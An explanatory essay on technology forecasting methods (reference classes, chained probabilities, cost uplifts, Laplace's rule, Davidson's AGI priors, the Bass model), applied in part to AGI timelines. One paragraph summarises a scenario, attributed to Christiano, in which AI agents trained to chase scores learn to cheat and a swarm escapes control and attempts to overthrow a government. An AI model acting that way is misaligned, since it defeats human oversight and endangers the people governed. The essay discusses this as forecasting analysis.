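# Reference classes, analogies and multi-step scenarios in technology forecasting

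## Two ways to forecast a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict whether a technology will arrive, when, and with what consequences. There are two broad ways to do it. A forecaster can look at what happened to similar technologies and expect something similar. Or she can work out the steps needed for the technology to arrive, judge how likely each one is, and combine those judgments. The two methods often give different answers, sometimes very different ones, and the standard example comes from a school textbook.

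In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to design it. According to his account in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team met every Friday afternoon for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. He then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

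Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, a team member who was an expert in curriculum development, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and say how much longer they had needed from the point this team had reached. Fox replied that about 40% of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken between seven and ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average compared with the others. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

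*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints an earlier account, from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which adds that the people in the room had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting. None of them disputed that Fox's figures were relevant, but they stopped discussing them. Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, even though he had known about the other teams all along. He had not connected them with his own team until someone asked.

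Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means judging a case by its own details, here the number of chapters to write and the time the first two had taken. Taking the outside view means judging it by the record of similar cases. (Later writers have used "outside view" much more broadly, and its meaning is now disputed.) In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already drawn the distinction in terms of information. A publisher has singular information about a new novel's author, style and plot, and distributional information about the sales of novels in general. They argued that people lean on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

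### Reference classes and analogies

Fox's other teams formed a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a forecaster picks by a stated rule and whose outcomes she uses to forecast a new case. The rule here was something like "teams that set out to write a curriculum where none existed, taken at the stage we have reached". A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the class, and the base rate of failure here was 40%. Reference class forecasting uses the whole distribution of outcomes. For the textbook, the forecast would be a 40% chance of no book, and otherwise a book in seven to ten years.

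The forecaster can adjust from that starting point. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only that she lives in New York City. Your best guess is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you raise your guess a bit. Fox's remark that Kahneman's team was slightly below average called for a similarly small adjustment, toward a more pessimistic forecast.

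The class consisted of whatever cases one man could recall in a meeting, and Kahneman concedes that it fell short of scientific standards. But it had several members, and their outcomes differed, which distinguishes a reference class from an analogy. An analogy is a comparison with one or a few past cases chosen for their resemblance to the new one. People mostly use analogies. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* team that he typically used one comparable film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two.

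Suppose Fox had remembered only one team. If that team had given up, he would have predicted that the textbook would never appear. If it had taken seven years, he would have predicted seven years, without knowing that four in ten teams never finish. A single case can't show how much outcomes vary, and any base rate calculated from it must be 0% or 100%. The choice of case can also be biased, because people looking for an analogy usually know how the earlier case turned out and can easily find the resemblance strongest when the outcome is the one they want.

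Adding cases helps with the first problem. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. But adding cases that someone chose because they felt similar doesn't produce a reference class, which consists of all the cases that satisfy a rule, even if there are only five.

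### Scenarios and chains of steps

A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, with or without probabilities attached. The curriculum team had one in mind, a rough plan to write the remaining chapters at about the pace of the first two and then submit. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) attributes overly optimistic forecasts to this habit of anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios. The plan allowed no time for the divorces, illnesses and troubles with bureaucracies that delayed the work, because nobody could have foreseen those particular problems.

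A chained forecast adds arithmetic to the story. The forecaster splits the outcome into successive steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, where the conditional probability of a step is its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps A, B and C the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the textbook example, A is the team finishing the book, B is the ministry accepting it, and C is schools using it. Based on Fox's record, the probability of A is 60%. The other two probabilities are invented for illustration. If the ministry accepts half the books it receives, and schools use half of those it accepts, the chance that schools use the team's book is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Out of 100 such teams, 60 would finish, 30 would get the ministry's approval, and 15 would have their book used in schools.

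The word "given" matters here. Out of all hundred teams, only 30 win approval and only 15 reach a classroom, so the overall probabilities of B and C are 30% and 15%. A forecaster who multiplied those would get 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15, or under 3%, because she would have counted the risk of never finishing three times. The condition also includes how the earlier steps happened. Kahneman's team did finish, but it took eight years, and by then the ministry was no longer very interested. Anyone who had estimated the probability of the second step with a two-year project in mind would have put it too high.

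The chain rule is a theorem and holds for any events, but a forecast that uses it can still be wrong if the list of steps or the probabilities assigned to them contain errors. Small errors in several probabilities carry through into their product.

An outcome that needs every one of several events is a conjunction, and an outcome that needs at least one of them is a disjunction. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that opens on time only if there is no late delivery, strike, freak weather or other disturbance. If there are ten possible disturbances, each independent and with a 5% chance of happening, the probability of avoiding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of delay, even though each disturbance is unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky held that people do not account for this intuitively, and that adding a margin for slippage rarely makes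 up for it because the padded estimate stays too close to the original. Thinking in steps need not make a forecaster optimistic if the forecaster also multiplies the probabilities, which Kahneman's colleagues never did.

A third method, trend extrapolation, continues a measured series into the future. It relies on the technology's own past measurements rather than on a comparison with other technologies or a chain of steps. The curriculum team did this crudely when it projected from two chapters to a whole book, and its forecast was wrong because the first chapters were the easy ones and enthusiasm was at its peak. The method is much more defensible with a longer and steadier series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, also treats trend extrapolation as separate from scenario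 planning.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a company has a working laboratory cell of a new type of battery for lorries. Will lorries with this battery be on sale within ten years?

A forecaster taking the outside view starts with a rule for selecting past cases, such as every new battery chemistry that had a working laboratory cell and a company behind it at least ten years ago. Suppose she finds forty, and four of them went on sale within ten years of reaching that stage. Her base rate is 10%. If this company has more money than most of the companies behind those forty had, she may raise her forecast to 12% or 15%, but she will want a good reason to go much higher.

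Her colleague divides the forecast into four steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. He gives 80% to the cell surviving enough charging cycles, 70% to a factory being able to make it in quantity, 70% to the price falling far enough to compete, and 80% to a lorry maker adopting it and regulators approving it. Multiplying these gives about 31%, three times the base rate, and none of the individual estimates looks unreasonable.

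Part of the gap probably arises because his chain leaves out the chance that the company runs out of money, loses a patent suit or is beaten to market by a rival. The forty earlier companies ran into all of those problems, so their record includes the effects even if no one can list them. Her figure could also be too low, because some of the forty may have had hopeless cells, and a cell that has already passed tests they failed doesn't belong with them. His figure may even be too low as well, because his chain follows only one route to market, and the company could sell the design to a bigger firm that takes another. The two percentages alone aren't enough to determine which of these errors is largest.

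McKinsey Quarterly describes a real case of the same kind. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on an ongoing investment from the bottom up, by tracing its path through the key steps and milestones. Their median forecast was about 50%. The group then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. McKinsey counts this as a win for the outside view. That is plausible, but we can't tell which forecast was closer without knowing the eventual return.

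### Telling skill from luck

Even once the outcome is known, a single case is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Fox's figures implied seven to ten years and the book took eight, but Kahneman calls this accuracy a fluke that "should not count as evidence for the validity of the outside view". If the invented battery goes on sale, that won't refute the forecaster who said 10%, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

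Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster by. Someone who gives every new battery a 10% chance of success is perfectly calibrated if one in ten succeeds, but those forecasts don't help identify which batteries will succeed.

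The Brier score takes in both things. For a yes-or-no question, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result; then average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. If the battery fails, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the 31% forecast about 0.10. If it succeeds, they score 0.81 and about 0.48, so the confident forecaster pays heavily for being wrong. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score.)

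### Why the choice matters for AI

Both methods are hard to apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Definitions vary, so a forecast makes sense only alongside the definition it uses. Sarma and colleagues, who say language models wrote most of their text under human direction, use "most economically valuable work" as their standard.

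The outside view is hard to apply to AGI because there is no record of earlier AGIs to consult. Whether anyone has built one has only recently come into dispute. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay on a newer model from the AI company Anthropic, says only that it has "almost" arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Even if Astra counts, a class with a few disputed and very recent members gives forecasters no track record of what happens next.

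Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasting questions essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. They said an expert answering these has only singular information, which is information about the case itself. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that AGI is unprecedented, which makes historical analogies "of limited value", but they still use one. To suggest how long AI might take to change the economy once it is able to, they cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. They then warn that software spreads faster than electric motors did. It is hard to think about a new technology without drawing on past cases, so forecasters have to decide which ones to use. Someone who chooses electrification will expect slower change than someone who chooses ChatGPT, which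 had 100 million users within two months.

Forecasts built from steps, meanwhile, have many of them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, works with a sequence of milestones. The first is an AI that can take over AI research, and the second, reached with that AI's help, is one that can automate all white-collar work. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group's members now expect the first in 2027 and give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the milestones come in that order, the figure for the second already includes the chance of the first, so multiplying the two would repeat the textbook mistake by counting the chance of the first twice.

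Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes a longer scenario. AI automates AI research, and then come billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Their training has taught them to chase high scores and to cheat, and the available fixes don't reliably work. A swarm of them gets out of control and tries to overthrow a government. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The AI Futures Project's date for its first milestone likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both forecasts are conditional. To get an overall probability of takeover from Christiano's estimate, one has to multiply it by the chance that his condition holds, then add the chance that the condition fails and a takeover happens anyway.

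No one can yet rely on forecasters' scores either. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check calibration against, and that AI experts, whatever they know about the systems, have no track record of predicting AGI.

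## How past cases are turned into a forecast

Seymour Fox drew his reference class of curriculum teams from memory. Governments keep better records of what their roads and railways cost, and transport planners were the first to use reference class forecasting as an official procedure. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes the version he and the consultancy Cowi developed for the UK Department for Transport. From August 2004, local authorities seeking government money for a transport project had to use it.

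After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. The forecasts did not improve over the seventy years covered by Flyvbjerg's data. If planners were only making technical mistakes, they would overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and their errors should shrink as their methods improve. Flyvbjerg concluded that the forecasts were biased because some planners were too optimistic and some promoters deliberately quoted low figures to win approval.

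### Allowances for cost overruns

The procedure has three steps. The first is to choose a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the projects are comparable. Flyvbjerg put motorways, local roads, bicycle paths and bus lanes in one class because statistical tests suggested that they had similar risks of cost overrun. He put metros, light rail and high-speed rail in another. The second is to work out the distribution of outcomes. For roads, he calculated how far the final cost of each of 172 completed projects had exceeded the estimate. The third is to find the new project's place in that distribution.

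The planner decides how much risk of an overrun she will accept. Of the 172 past roads, about 138, or 80%, overran by 32% or less. If she adds 32% to the estimate for a new road, she accepts a 20% risk, because that allowance would have been enough for 80% of the past roads. Flyvbjerg calls the added percentage an uplift.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
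| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A motorway with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million, £132 million or £145 million, depending on the risk. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level only for funders who can accept a high risk or who have many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. A city with one tram line to build and nobody to ask for more money should choose a lower risk. (His own rail example contains a slip. He raises a £300 million estimate by 57% and gets £504 million, but the answer is £471 million. The larger figure matches the 68% uplift.)

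The first recorded use of reference class forecasting came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% to reach about £320 million. Using uplifts based on past rail projects, Arup got £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. So the promoter's allowance was smaller than the overrun on more than half of those past projects. Arup thought its own figures were probably low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made at the final decision to build, and this project was at an earlier and riskier stage. Edinburgh's trams opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. Because the plans had changed in the meantime, that cost can't properly test the £400 million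 figure, though it gives little support to the promoter's £320 million.

Flyvbjerg's procedure forecasts the error in an estimate, so someone still has to produce the estimate in the usual way. It also assumes that today's estimators make the same errors as their predecessors. The uplift will be too large if estimators have become more careful, and too small if promoters lower their estimates because they know an official will add 57%. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only for managers with evidence that they estimate costs much better than their colleagues did for the projects in the reference class. He also warns that contractors may spend a large reserve just because it exists.

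New technologies usually have too few records. The 2004 guidance gave an uplift of between 10% and 200% for IT projects, with no distribution behind it, so a planner could not match the allowance to a level of risk. Flyvbjerg concedes that it is harder to choose a class for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. The 172 roads had also all been finished, whereas a forecaster considering something nobody has ever built has no completed examples and has to estimate how much longer it will be until someone builds it.

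### Waiting for a first success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to an unbroken run of failures. Suppose people have tried and failed to build something every year for n years. Assume that the chance of success, x, is the same each year, and that we know so little about x that we consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

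For a given x, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of x is

∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years all fail, given that the first n did, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success:

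P(success within the next m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

For next year alone, this is 1/(n + 2). *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) explains the result by imagining one success and one failure before the real record began. The probability is then the fraction of all trials, real and imaginary, that were successes.

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as software that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person for the same work. He counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which people usually take as the start of AI research. That made 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020, with 16 more to the end of 2036. The rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI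 in those 16 years. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with a 2016 forecast by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance within twenty years.

Davidson considers this much too high. With n = 0, the same formula would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The rule's early predictions also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade drops to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

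People often use Laplace's rule without knowing it when they reason that something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many more. After 64 years without success, the rule gives even odds of success within another 65 years. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. We don't expect it to be demolished within another month, because we know that most buildings last much longer.

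His remedy is to use what we know about similar projects to choose the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Laplace's rule fixes f at 1/2. If f is 1/300, it is as if we had seen one success and 299 failures before the project began. In general, one imaginary success goes with 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. Call that number b. After n real failures, the chance that the next year fails too is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). For the year after that, it is (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. By the chain rule, the chance that m more years all fail is the product of m such fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of success is therefore

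P(success within the next m years) = m/(1/f − 1 + n + m)

With 64 failed years and 16 to come, the choice of f has a large effect:

| First-trial probability f | Period with even odds of success, judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% |

The 64 failures matter less than one might expect. If someone started with f at 1/2, the failures reduce the chance of success in the next year to 1/66. If they started at 1/300, the chance falls only to 1/364, because a person who expected a wait of centuries learns little from the first few decades. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 cannot defend that figure by pointing to decades of failure. Within this framework, they must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably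 take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson chose f using four reference classes, each of which suggests only a value or a limit for f. None of them gives a distribution of dates for AGI the way the 172 roads gave a distribution of overruns.

| Reference class | Suggested f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
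| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 successful efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes omits the fields that failed, so his cautious estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century. With m = 100 and n = 0 in the formula, that chance corresponds to f = 1/300.

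The second class is a check on the method. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If he gave all of them a high f, he would have to expect several to arrive every decade, but he expects fewer than 0.5. The third class rests on the assumption that history contains two transformative developments. AGI must be less likely in any given year than a transformative development of any kind. The figure for conjectures comes from the research group AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

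The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. With roads, a planner could have good records and close resemblance at once. Davidson had to trade one for the other, and he calls all four arguments "fairly weak". He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his best guess for f as 4%, which is really the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from f = 1/300.)

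### From 4% to 8%

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%, twice what the formula gives for f = 1/300. The difference comes mainly from the choice of what to count as a trial.

A calendar year is the simplest unit, but a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. So Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial. He assumed that his calendar-year figures were right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, and he estimated that AI research was growing at about 11%. Each year of AI research then contains about as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field, so the 64 failed years count as about 160 and the 16 future years as about 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

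He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system as one trial. He expected very many trials before 2036 because computing was becoming cheaper and companies were spending more on it. His central estimate on this basis was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date.

The starting date makes less difference when a trial is a calendar year. With f at 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it back to 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, lowers the chance to 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each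 year by the technological progress made in it, the figure rose to about 3%.

The last input is the number of imaginary successes, which determines how firmly the forecaster holds to her first estimate. Using half a success instead of one gives the real failures more weight and lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Davidson then combined the versions. In his central case, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had made AGI by 2020 look likely, which produced the 8%. More conservative inputs gave 1%, and more aggressive ones gave 18%. For 2100, the central, conservative and aggressive figures were 20%, 5% and 35%.

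### Objections to Davidson's estimate

The formula does not include how well AI systems perform. A year with no progress and a year of near success both count as failures. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, to give people a starting point they could adjust. He acknowledged that this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. He calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

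That year passed without any system generally accepted as AGI, so by his method the forecast should have fallen while AI was improving quickly. Faster growth in researchers or computing power would raise the figure, but better results would not. I think this is the most damaging objection to using the 8% as a final forecast, but it doesn't rule out using the figure as a starting point.

A second complaint is that the chance of success should not be constant. Davidson's basic model treats the first year of research as the most promising, although early researchers still had all the work ahead of them. He therefore built versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because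 success in the early decades becomes very unlikely, so more of the 25% has to fall later.

This result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. Suppose we knew of two, each of which people had been attempting since 1956. Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036, and the chance of both would be 4%. With three, it would be 0.8%. Two forecasters could therefore use the same rule and disagree by a factor of 25 because one claims to know that three achievements are missing.

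Davidson argues that the method doesn't make everything look possible. The inputs for the philosopher's stone, for example, would be different from those for AGI, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries, and there is good reason to think that it can't exist. The chance of impossibility also matters for AGI. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise set f at 1/10. After 64 failures, she should raise that chance to 67%, which lowers her estimate for 2036 from 18% to about 6%. With f at 1/300, the chance that AGI is impossible rises only from 20% to 23%. Davidson counts the large swings that a high f produces as a reason to avoid one.

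Finally, the reference classes are too vague to distinguish between definitions of AGI. A program that does most economically valuable work is an easier target than one that matches any human at virtually everything, but both belong to the class of ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. Davidson admits that a small change in the definition might not change his judgments. People now disagree about whether AGI already exists, so they may not agree on whether the latest year counts as a failure.

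### Forecasting from a few analogues

A forecaster with only a few comparable cases has to use them as analogies. In 2007, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong set out a procedure for this, which they called structured analogies. An administrator sends several experts a description of the new situation and a list of possible outcomes. Each expert works alone, lists as many similar past cases as she can, rates how similar each one is, and notes which outcome on the list it matches. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of each expert's most similar case.

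Suppose the question is whether a large lorry maker will buy the invented battery company from the previous section, license its design or walk away. An expert recalls three earlier deals and rates their similarity at 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. Her forecast is the outcome of the most similar deal, which was a licence, even if her instinct is that the lorry maker will walk away. This fixed rule prevents her from changing the conclusion after she has rated the cases, though her choice and rating of them can still be biased.

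Forecasters of new products often want a sales curve instead of a single outcome. A common choice is the Bass model, after the marketing scholar Frank Bass, which forecasts how many people will buy a new kind of product for the first time. It has three inputs. M is the number of people who will eventually buy. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that someone who hasn't bought yet will do so in a given period regardless of what others have done. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance grows as other people buy, which *The Bass Model*, a marketing text, attributes to word of mouth. If N people have bought so far, then

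sales in the next period = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

The first bracket grows as word spreads, and the second shrinks as potential customers run out, so sales rise to a peak and then fall. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give the time of the peak as ln(q/p)/(p + q) and its height as M(p + q)²/(4q). If M is 10 million households, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, 200,000 households buy in the first year. Sales peak after about seven years at 1.1 million a year, when about half of the households own the product.

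With several years of sales data, an analyst can estimate the three inputs directly. But according to the same notes, these estimates are unstable until sales have both taken off and slowed down, which are the events a company most wants to predict. Before launch there are no sales data. A survey can give some idea of how many people would buy, but people can't easily say how much their neighbours will influence them in five years. So analysts borrow coefficients from earlier products, and the forecast depends on which product they choose. In the example above, about 2.5 million households own the product after five years. A q of 0.3 would lower that forecast to 2.0 million, and a q of 0.5 would raise it to 3.2 million.

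Bass and his colleagues did this for the American satellite television service DIRECTV. As they describe in *DIRECTV*, they made a five-year forecast of subscriptions in 1992, about two years before the service began. They took the model's inputs partly from a survey of potential customers' intentions and partly from what they call "guessing by analogy". They compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good".

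The result is impressive for a product that nobody could yet buy, but it is a single case, and the forecasters judged it themselves. The service also succeeded, and the Bass model assumes success. As long as p is above zero, everyone in M eventually buys, and the model predicts only when. To estimate the chance that a product fails outright, a forecaster needs a base rate from a class that includes failures, like Fox's 40% of teams that never finished.

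Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. According to *The Bass Model In Action*, the US Department of Energy used the Bass model in 1980 to forecast the adoption of solar batteries, and surveyed home builders to help choose p and q. The department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for owners to be satisfied and recommend it, so it postponed a wide introduction. We can't know whether the forecast was right, because the early launch never took place.

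Analysts can rely less on a few hand-picked products if they draw on many. *New Models from Old* uses the sales histories of dissimilar products to estimate how much the Bass coefficients vary across products. The analyst uses that distribution to make a first forecast for a new product, then revises it as sales figures come in. Flyvbjerg did something similar with roads, but his reference class supplied cost overruns instead of coefficients for a curve.

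Forecasts also improve when a known feature of the new product helps predict where in the distribution it will fall. In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that consumer durables with a longer incubation time, the time between development and launch, had a lower coefficient of innovation and a later peak in sales. Including incubation time in the model significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life, when few sales figures are available.

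## Where comparisons with the past mislead

All of these methods start with someone choosing which past cases to use, and the arithmetic can't make up for a bad choice.

### One case, several base rates

Suppose the forecaster in the battery example looks again at the forty chemistries behind her 10% base rate. Twelve had a vehicle maker as an investor, and three of those succeeded. Eight had a solid electrolyte, and all eight failed. The new battery has both features, so she could correctly calculate its base rate as 10%, 25% or 0%, depending on which group she uses.

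Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, whose estimated chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether he is classed with Englishmen of fifty or with consumptives. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including some that treat it as a degree of belief, and not just those that define it as a frequency. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. The battery then has no single probability of success, only a probability given its electrolyte, another given its investor, and so on. That removes the contradiction between the three figures, but Hájek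 concedes that the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across many simultaneous predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. The tools therefore help an insurer making thousands of predictions more than someone forecasting the arrival of AGI.

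### Too few cases, or too little likeness

One remedy is to match the new case on every feature that affects the outcome, though each added feature shrinks the class. The philosopher James Franklin has proposed a rule of this kind, under which an appraiser would compare a house with others that have the same number of bathrooms and ignore the colour of the owners' eyes. Among the forty batteries, perhaps only two had both a solid electrolyte and a vehicle maker behind them. Both failed, but that is very little evidence, because two technologies with even chances of success would both fail a quarter of the time.

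A wider reference class includes more cases, but they are less alike. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) lists the events that came closest to a complete break with the past: the invention of writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Societies eventually absorbed all of them. He infers that AI's typical effects will probably be governable too, though its extreme effects might not be. But a plague and a communications network have almost nothing in common except disruption, so it is hard to know what their record implies about software.

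### Failures missing from the record

An event that wiped out humanity could not appear on Makrehchi's list, because nobody would be left to compile it. More ordinary failures go missing too; for example, companies that give up on a battery rarely publish a history of the attempt. If the records of sixteen of the thirty-six failures had been lost, the forecaster would have counted four successes among twenty-four chemistries and put the base rate at 17%. Davidson's list of successful research efforts also left out failures.

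People who compare AI with steam, electricity and the computer are choosing from a list of successes. If the question is whether AI will transform the economy, a fair reference class would have to include technologies that once looked just as promising but failed, such as supersonic airliners, which entered regular passenger service in 1976 and which airlines gave up in 2003. Leaving out the failures matters less if the question is how long a successful technology takes to spread.

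### A cause that the new case lacks

A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that the older services started slowly for reasons that didn't apply to ChatGPT. A social network isn't much use until your friends join, whereas ChatGPT was useful to a single person on the first day. Spotify at first admitted people by invitation only, and Netflix launched with a small catalogue and required a subscription.

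So the chart is poor evidence that people now take up new technologies faster in general. It also stops after two months, when most users were curious early adopters. A year later, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

### Choosing the analogy last

Makrehchi compares AI with three earlier technologies and draws a different lesson from each. Nuclear technology suggests strict controls against rare disasters. The Industrial Revolution suggests long-run growth with painful disruption for workers, and fifty years of computing suggest falling prices and a few dominant producers. He deliberately uses all three, whereas someone who uses only one can pick whichever supports a conclusion they already hold. Readers have trouble spotting this because the finished argument still starts with history and ends with a forecast.

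### Does AI have a reference class?

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they take an inside view. He suggested that they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because the method needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and nothing in the past was similar enough to AI. Looser comparisons are only analogies, he wrote, and people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. The right class was obvious for Kahneman's textbook, where a forecaster could ask an expert what happened the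 last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

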